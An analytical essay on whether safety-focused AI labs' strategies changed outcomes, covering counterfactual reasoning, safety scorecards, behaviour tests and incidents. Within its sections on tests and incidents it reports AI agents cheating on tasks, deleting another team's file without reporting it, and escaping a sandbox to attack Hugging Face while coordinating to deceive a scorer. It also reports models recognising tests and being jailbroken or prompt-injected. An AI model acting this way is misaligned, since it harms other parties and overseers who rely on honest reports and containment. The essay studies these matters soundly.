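# Can we tell whether a safety-focused AI lab's strategy made a difference?

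## What would it mean for a lab's safety strategy to make a difference?

A handful of companies, called frontier labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some frontier labs are safety-focused, meaning that they present reducing severe AI risk as a main reason they exist. The label describes a lab's stated strategy, not how safe the lab is.

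A safety-focused AI lab builds a technology that its founders think could cause a catastrophe, which is an unusual strategy. Its defenders argue that others will build the technology anyway, and that a careful developer can make its own systems safer and encourage its rivals to adopt better practices. Critics argue that another well-funded competitor mostly makes everyone go faster. Both sides are making claims about what a lab caused, so judging them depends on what would have happened without the lab, which nobody has observed.

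### Three versions of the strategy

Safety-focused labs have started with quite different plans. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company and said that having no financial obligations would let it focus on benefiting humanity. Its founders thought it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. By then, they wanted there to be a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI planned to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

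OpenAI had changed that plan by 2019. It had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees can earn a return up to a limit. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch press release, which included the hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is now missing from OpenAI's own page. One missing word proves little, but anyone measuring the effect of a lab's strategy has to say which version they mean and its date.

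Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that several former employees said the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also cited personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

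Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained why people with these worries should train frontier models themselves. It argued that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce compelling evidence of it. The company acknowledged that research done for safety's sake might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude, its model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

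Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, does not plan a stream of commercial products. Its only goal and only planned product is a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). The company says its business model insulates the work from short-term commercial pressure, and it intends to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), it had raised $7 billion by late August 2026 and had not yet unveiled a product.

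Anthropic's plan depends on rivals watching what it does. Safe Superintelligence has nothing on sale, so it can hardly lead its competitors by example in the market. If it changes what other labs do, it will probably be through a technical result or by drawing researchers and money away from them.

### Anthropic's theory of change

An organisation's theory of change sets out the steps by which it expects its actions to bring about the result it wants. Anthropic has written one for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was first published in September 2023 and ties safeguards to what its models can do. The original RSP was built on if-then commitments. If a model gained a specified dangerous capability, such as being able to help substantially in making a biological weapon, Anthropic was to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The weights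 are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models they would apply to were still several generations away. Other labs now have policies of this type, which are commonly called frontier safety frameworks.

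When Anthropic (2026) released the third version of the RSP in February 2026, it described how it had hoped the first would work. Inside the company, the policy was meant to speed up work on safeguards by requiring staff to have them ready before training or launching a new model. Outside the company, Anthropic hoped for a race to the top, in which one lab's safety practices push its competitors to match or exceed them, until such policies become an industry standard or inform the law. It also expected the capability thresholds to create consensus about risk. When it reached an important threshold, it would apply the safeguards to itself and use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act too. For the highest thresholds it counted on collective action, because it doubted that a single company could, for instance, make a model robust against misuse by states. It hoped that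 by then the world would see the danger clearly enough for governments to coordinate.

Anthropic controls only the forcing function. Everything after it depends on others being persuaded or pressured, and the hope for collective action depends on the consensus forming first.

After two and a half years, Anthropic judged the results of its policy to be mixed. It counted the forcing function and the race to the top as successes, citing safeguards it had built to comply and similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months. The consensus mostly did not form. Capability levels were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question,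 and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments also moved slowly. Anthropic therefore split the policy into what it plans to do regardless of what others do and what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic is assessing its own policy here. The two successes it reports are causal claims, since they imply that the safeguards and the rival frameworks would have come later, or in a weaker form, without the RSP. Its evidence that the RSP influenced the rival frameworks is mostly their timing. Its admissions of failure look more candid, but they also supply the argument for the loosening of the policy that Anthropic was announcing.

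### The dispute of October and November 2026

On 21 October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's strategy in a post on X replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine complaints, which include $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, an RSP without the old unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that a good fraction of this follows from the theory of change that Anthropic has held for years, in which a lab raises industry standards by showing that responsible development is possible. He said he had learned "repeatedly" that this works far better from the frontier. He called the spending ordinary business, defended the changes to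 the RSP as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled some of the other episodes better. He also listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One of them, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), was a four-month delay in the general release of its Mythos-class models.

Four weeks later, on the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be first with self-improving AI while warning that such AI might escape human control and give too few people too much power. They accuse the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and they conclude that it is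 "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that AI safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, although the two groups rarely agree. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,000 within a week. Some of the criticism comes from people who worked at the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, said that his former colleagues are well aware of the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect any rival to be less careful, according to Fortune (2026).

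The two sides contradict each other surprisingly little, because they apply different tests. Amodei compares Anthropic at the frontier with Anthropic somewhere behind it, and looks at how the rest of the industry responds. The signatories judge Anthropic against its own warnings, which doesn't involve a comparison with another course of events. A company could fail their test and still leave the world safer than it would have been without the company, or pass and change nothing. Mowshowitz allows for the first possibility when he writes that one can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

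Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Even if they are right, that doesn't show whether Anthropic makes disaster more or less likely overall. The driver is the person most likely to crash a car, but the passengers wouldn't necessarily be safer with someone else driving. Similarly, a leading lab may be the likeliest source of a disaster and still reduce the overall risk, if whoever would have led in its place is worse.

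### Two histories, one observed

A lab's strategy made a difference if what happened differs from what would have happened without it. The alternative history, called the counterfactual, starts from the same world except that the strategy, policy or lab in question is absent, and events unfold from there. The causal effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual.

A little notation makes the moving parts visible. Let *Y* be some outcome that people care about, say the number of rival labs with a published safety framework. Write *Y*(*s*) for the value it takes when the lab follows strategy *s*, and *Y*(*a*) for the value it would take under some alternative *a*. The causal effect of *s* rather than *a* on this outcome is then

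*Y*(*s*) − *Y*(*a*).

The lab did follow *s*, so we can observe the first term at best, and never the second. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, we can't observe what would have happened to that patient without it. Medical researchers therefore give the drug to several hundred people, chosen at random, and withhold it from several hundred others, so that each group can stand in for what would have happened to the other. We can't do this with Anthropic because there is only one. The strategy has also already influenced the rival labs that might serve as a comparison, since they read Anthropic's policies and compete for its customers.

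The formula also leaves *a* and *Y* undefined. People who argue about whether a lab has done good tend to define them differently without saying so.

### What is the lab being compared with?

The most drastic alternative is that the lab never exists. Critics who say that Anthropic sped up the AI race usually have this scenario in mind, and it requires many assumptions about what the founders and investors would have done instead. The team that became Anthropic had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. If they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful, more capable, or both. Investors would have put their money elsewhere, quite possibly into another AI company.

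Another alternative keeps the lab but removes its safety focus, making Anthropic an ordinary commercial developer with the same talent and computers. This comparison is meant to separate the effect of the safety focus from the effect of adding one more competitor. But most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, and they came because of the mission. Without it, many of them would presumably have worked elsewhere, so the lab would not have had the same talent.

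Or the lab might keep its safety focus but stay behind the frontier, working on smaller models or holding back its best ones, much as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. Amodei's defence depends on this comparison. So did the remark "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin held against the company. It is among the episodes that Amodei agreed the company could have handled better. In 2023 Anthropic argued that safety researchers limited to systems far behind the frontier would make much slower progress on vital work. Someone who rejects that argument can still think it good that Anthropic exists, while wishing it were smaller and slower.

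The narrowest alternative removes only the RSP, leaving Anthropic at the frontier with the same mission and staff. This is the easiest of the four histories to study, because a policy has a date and leaves documents behind. But it also settles the least. Even if the RSP changed nothing, Anthropic might still have mattered a great deal through its research or lobbying, and evidence that the RSP did much good would not show that founding the company was a good idea.

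The right alternative for comparison depends on who is asking. A donor deciding whether to back a new safety-focused lab needs to know what would have happened without such a lab. A board considering whether to slow down needs to know what would have happened if the lab had trailed its rivals. A legislator considering whether to require scaling policies mostly wants to know what effect the lab's policy had.

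### A difference to what?

The outcomes vary just as much. The most immediate is the lab's own conduct: the tests it runs, the safeguards it builds, and the releases it delays. The next is the conduct of rivals, where any race to the top would have to be visible.

A third outcome is the law, where the parties disagree about whether Anthropic has helped or hindered safety regulation. Anthropic says the principles behind its RSP and similar voluntary standards helped inform early rules. It cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as governments' first steps towards requiring published frameworks. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, but both accounts could be true of different bills.

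The fourth is the pace of AI development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year, even as Amodei called for a slowdown. That is awkward for the company, but comparing one year with the next doesn't show that Anthropic made AI as a whole move faster. To show that, we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had not existed, or had not done some particular thing. Other labs may have been speeding up for reasons of their own.

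The last outcome is the chance of catastrophe, which gives the other four most of their importance. It is also the hardest to find evidence about, because we can't observe even the first term of the formula the way we can by counting rival frameworks. A few years without a catastrophe are consistent with both a small risk and a fairly large one.

The effect on this outcome also depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which nobody knows. Anthropic described three scenarios in 2023. If safety is easy, and existing techniques are largely sufficient, much less depends on what the company does. If it is difficult but possible, a lab that finds safe training methods and spreads them could matter enormously. If it is essentially impossible, Anthropic saw its role as gathering the evidence and warning the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous systems.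 The same conduct therefore has very different value in each scenario. For example, showing that AI can be built responsibly raises standards in the middle scenario, but in the pessimistic one it might do harm by reassuring people about something that should alarm them.

### One lab, opposite answers

An invented example shows how the two blanks interact. Imagine a lab that trains frontier models and publishes a scaling policy. Five years after its founding, three rivals have adopted similar policies, and AI systems have just reached some dangerous capability. Suppose that without the lab, only one rival would have adopted such a policy, and the capability would have arrived six months later. Compared with that history, the lab helped by leading two more rivals to adopt policies, but did harm by bringing the dangerous capability six months closer.

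The second comparison keeps the lab and removes only its policy. Suppose that one rival would again have adopted its own policy, and that, without the delay the lab's policy caused to a training run, the dangerous capability would have arrived a month *earlier*. Compared with this history, the policy led two more rivals to adopt policies and delayed the capability by a month. The observed record is the same in both comparisons, yet a critic can truthfully say that the lab sped AI up, and a defender that its policy slowed AI down. We can't answer whether the strategy made a difference until we specify both the alternative and the outcome.

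Even with both fixed, we can't tell from the figures whether two more policies are worth six lost months. That depends on how each affects the chance of catastrophe, which depends on whether the rivals would keep to their policies when that required sacrifices, and on what anyone would have done with the extra six months.

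## What can be measured about a lab's safety?

The chance of catastrophe matters most, but researchers have almost no events from which to estimate it, because no frontier model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that safety-focused labs exist to prevent.

### What a clean record can rule out

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for events that have not happened yet. Suppose that each year of a lab's work carries the same probability *p* of a catastrophe, and that the years are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of getting through *n* such years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve:

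(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound.

Five labs working for five years make 25 lab-years, and 3/25 is 12%, so a clean record over that period can't rule out a risk of about 12% per lab per year. The true risk may be a thousand times lower, but the record is too short to show it. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 clean lab-years, or sixty years for five labs.

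Comparing two labs is even harder. Suppose a careless lab has a 1% yearly risk and a careful lab has halved that to 0.5%, which would be a major achievement. The careless lab has a 95.1% chance of five clean years, and the careful lab has a 97.5% chance. Five clean years are only about 1.03 times as likely at the careful lab, so they are very weak evidence that a lab is the careful one.

Even this overstates what the record can show, because lab-years are not independent. Labs hire one another's staff, train models in similar ways and copy published techniques, so a flaw in a common safety method could affect all of them at once. If the labs' risks were perfectly correlated, 25 lab-years would amount to five trials, and the bound would be 45% (solved exactly, since the shortcut is inaccurate for small *n*).

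The risk also changes over time. For many of those years, models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so we can learn little about today's systems from the harmlessness of the chatbots of 2022. By 2026, according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for under $50 a run. Newer models don't necessarily behave better than older ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt.

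Researchers therefore measure proxies that they hope rise and fall with the risk. The proxies, ordered from furthest from actual harm to closest, are what labs put in writing, whether labs keep their promises, how models behave in tests, and recorded incidents.

### Published policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, what it does about them, and who inside the company has the authority to act. The researchers recorded a score, the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion.

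Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer's.

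Stelling and colleagues based these scores on whether a commitment was present in a company's documents, and they acknowledge that a company may not act on what it has written. A lab could also protect its models well but write very little about it. The 34% score is also for a policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

Most companies say that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues point out that this vagueness also makes it difficult to tell afterwards whether a company kept its commitment.

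### Kept promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights, and to make AI-generated images and sound identifiable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence of each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

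OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI received only one more "yes" than Anthropic across the 30 indicators. The two scorers had at first disagreed about nearly a quarter of the pairings, so a gap that small is weak evidence of a real difference between the two companies.

A "no" means only that the team did not find enough public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and the team excluded journalism and leaks. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had poor security, but others may have withheld details for good reason, since a detailed account of how a lab guards its weights could help someone steal them.

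A company can score a "yes" with little or no effort. Half of the companies earned all four points for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either. Apple earned four points in total. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they have strong commercial reasons to do anyway.

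That last example matters most for judging a strategy. If a company keeps a promise to do something it would have done anyway, the promise had no effect. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' score whether a company changed its conduct because of a commitment. They recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify this.

Companies can also avoid breaking an awkward promise by withdrawing it first. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. A scorecard that covers only the promises now in force would miss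 these changes.

### One grade for everything

The AI Safety Index combines documents, promises, tests and incidents into one grade for each company. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The indicators include whistleblower protection, military use and results on safety benchmarks. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domains.

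Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Meta received a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Anthropic earned its best grade, a B+, for sharing information. Its worst was a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for future systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored higher in that domain. Because each domain counts equally, improving by one grade in information sharing raises a company's overall score as much as improving by one grade in existential safety. The separate grades are therefore more useful than the overall score to readers worried mainly about catastrophe.

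The institute relies heavily on information from the companies it grades, and because it can't check their claims, it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It often can't tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. It doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely reveal it. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering is one of the 37 indicators.

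Anthropic's two first places are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the institute graded safety frameworks using indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. Changes in grades over time are hard to interpret too. OpenAI fell from C+ to C after the winter edition, but the institute had since added indicators for major incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. The drop may reflect worse conduct by OpenAI or these changes in the grading.

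### Tests of behaviour

Tests of a lab's models measure how the models behave, so a lab can't pass them by publishing a better document. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public set of such tests. One measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

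OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The differences among the leaders are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

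Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 55 points apart, more than the 50 points between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. Google is close behind OpenAI and Anthropic if we judge it by its best model, but last if we judge it by its worst. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Before comparing labs, we have to decide which model represents each one, and the result may depend on whether we choose its safest, most capable or most widely used model.

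The ranking also changes with the behaviour being tested. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Google's models did best against these attacks, which succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind.

Even two tests of cheating can rank labs differently. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). In Gray Swan's test five months later, which used newer models and different tasks, OpenAI did better than Anthropic.

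| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | 80.0% | 83.3% | OpenAI |
| Written framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | 34% | below 34% | Anthropic |
| Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | 2.66 | 2.28 | Anthropic |
| Cheating on cybersecurity tasks, July 2026 (Axios) | 7.8% | 12.6% | Anthropic |
| Cheating by the lab's best model, December 2026 (Gray Swan) | 4.1% | 0.8% | OpenAI |

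Measured cheating rates depend on how closely testers check and what they tell the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs. Telling the models not to cheat, and that they would fail if they did, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Rewording the instructions can thus change a model's score by more than the gap between most of the leading labs.

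The number of attempts also matters. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about a quarter of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past models' safeguards around half the time. It also noted that important evidence about how well safeguards work in real use is missing, partly because developers replace their models so quickly.

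A more basic worry about testing is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get an excellent score. Even a perfect test of a released model would leave out much of what makes a lab safe, such as how the lab guards its models' weights and how it uses new models internally before anyone outside can examine them.

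### Recorded incidents

Of the substitute measures, incidents are the closest to harm because something has actually gone wrong. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a public collection of 3,607 unverified reports from users that an AI agent had misbehaved. An AI model sorted the reports by type and severity, rating 121 severe and 1,468 negligible.

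A count of complaints doesn't adjust for how much each lab's agents are used. A lab with ten times as many users will get more complaints even if its agents are more reliable, and a lab whose customers are programmers will get more on the sites that programmers use. To compare labs, we would need the number of incidents per task, which requires usage figures from the labs.

One serious incident may be more informative than thousands of small ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. If the agents had escaped without damaging another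 company, the public might never have heard about it.

By December OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Perhaps the company had fixed the problem, or perhaps the test's 25 scenarios don't capture what 1,200 agents will do together.

Sometimes even the lab doesn't know whether it contributed to a harm. When Dario Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the company's system had been used, according to the Future of Life Institute.

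### When can a score stand in for safety?

Doctors face the same difficulty when the outcome they care about is rare or slow to appear. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in a randomised trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

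Irregular heartbeats were a warning sign, but counting them was a bad substitute for measuring survival. Similarly, a safety score is a good substitute for measuring the chance of catastrophe only if a strategy's effect on the score predicts its effect on that chance. A tendency for safer labs to have better scores isn't enough. The things being scored must themselves reduce the risk, and the strategy must not change the risk in some other way that the score misses.

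We can't check the first condition directly, because there have been no catastrophes to compare the scores with. Researchers could check it against smaller harms, for example by testing whether models that cheat less in Gray Swan's scenarios also cause fewer incidents per task at work. A correlation would be encouraging, but scores that predict smaller harms, such as deleted files, may not predict catastrophes.

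The second condition is a particular problem for safety-focused labs, because their strategy is supposed to change what other labs do. Critics' main complaint about Anthropic is that it makes its rivals go faster, and none of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators measures whether a company does this. The scores can also miss benefits. If Anthropic invented a safety method and every rival adopted it, as in a successful race to the top, the risk would fall everywhere, but Anthropic's lead in the rankings would shrink and might even disappear.

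A score also has to remain informative once labs try to raise it, and they can do so in many ways without lowering the risk. A lab can publish what it already does, answer a survey, add vague commitments to its framework, or train its models on tasks that resemble a well-known test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop labs from training on them directly, but a lab can still practise on similar scenarios. Testers have financial incentives too. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, Faisal notes.

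A lab can also score worse on safety for doing the right thing. If it searches its own records for escaped agents and publishes what it finds, it will have more reported incidents than a lab that never searched.

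## Do differences between labs reflect strategy or market position?

Anthropic led five of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, as Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Even if the grades measured safety perfectly, we couldn't conclude from them that Anthropic's founding focus on safety made it safer. Anthropic also differs from its rivals in its customers, finances, staff and place in the AI race, and a company with the same advantages and no safety mission might have earned the same grades.

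Luck is another possibility. If strategy made no difference and the order of the nine companies were random, Anthropic would still come first one time in nine, or 11%. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5% before they take a result seriously. If we count OpenAI as safety-focused too, the chance that the two would take the top two places is 1 in 36, or about 3%. The evidence therefore looks weak or fairly strong depending on how we label one company. Even if we ruled out luck, other differences between the labs could still explain the ranking.

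### More explanations than labs

To separate one cause from several others, researchers often fit an equation in which each cause adds something to the outcome. For AI labs it might be

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁(strategy) + *b*₂(customers) + *b*₃(lead) + *b*₄(money) + *b*₅(parent company).

The intercept, *b*₀, is the score of a lab with a zero on every factor. The other *b*s are the points each factor adds, and *b*₁ is the one we want to know.

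Six labs give us six scores, and so six equations with six unknowns. As long as no factor is an exact combination of the others, there is exactly one solution, and it reproduces all six scores. We could fit six rolls of a die just as exactly, so the perfect fit isn't evidence that the equation is right. Statisticians judge an equation, and estimate the uncertainty in each *b*, by how far its predictions are from the actual scores. Here every prediction matches, so we can't put a margin of error on *b*₁.

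Using all nine companies hardly helps, because whether a lab publishes its model weights and what kind of people join it probably matter too. Including those factors brings the equation to eight unknowns, which leaves only one of the nine scores to test it with. Testing more models would make each lab's score more precise but wouldn't add any labs. More years of data would help if labs often switched strategies, but Anthropic has presented itself as safety-focused since it was a start-up.

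When two factors divide labs in exactly the same way, no equation can separate their effects. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models (get past their safeguards) and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards may have held because both companies began with a mission to make AI go well, or because both are independent, whereas xAI belongs to SpaceX and Gemini comes from a division of Google. Both explanations divide the four labs in the same way, so the results don't support one over the other.

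### How the labs differ

A lab's customer base is a plausible confounder, meaning that it could influence both the lab's strategy and its safety record, so the two could move together without one causing the other. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June 2026 and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on such customers. A firm that gives an AI agent access to its files will pay for one that doesn't delete the wrong ones, so an ordinary company with the same customers would have good reason to reduce cheating and to advertise its models as safe. But customers can't explain everything, since OpenAI has a huge consumer business and its best model cheated less than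 Anthropic's in Gray Swan's December tests.

A lab's lead over its rivals also affects how careful it can be, because a lab that is well ahead can delay a release without losing many customers. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that they no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but said it was too dangerous to release to the public, as Thompson (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. The company's mission hadn't changed, and it may have been more patient in April because it now had the stronger model. But Mythos's hacking ability was a reason for caution whatever its rivals were doing.

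The lead can also change within months, so the result of a comparison can depend on when it is made. Axios put Anthropic ahead in early June. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic published before selling shares, that the company was struggling relative to OpenAI by the third quarter.

Leading labs also attract government attention. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to. Officials had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If we counted restricted releases as a sign of caution, we would credit both labs' strategies with decisions that officials pushed them to make.

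Labs also differ in how much money they have. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which has an even narrower safety mission, had raised about a twentieth as much. It has no product to test, so we can't compare the two labs' products to see what money adds to a similar strategy. Anthropic's $131 billion isn't all spare, since the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

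A rich parent company can pay for safety work, but it can also overrule the people who want it. Google DeepMind answers to Google, while Anthropic has no parent company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect most of the company's directors. This difference in corporate structure is partly a result of strategy, because Anthropic's founders designed the trust to protect the company's mission. A comparison that controlled for corporate structure would therefore also remove some of the effect of the founders' strategy.

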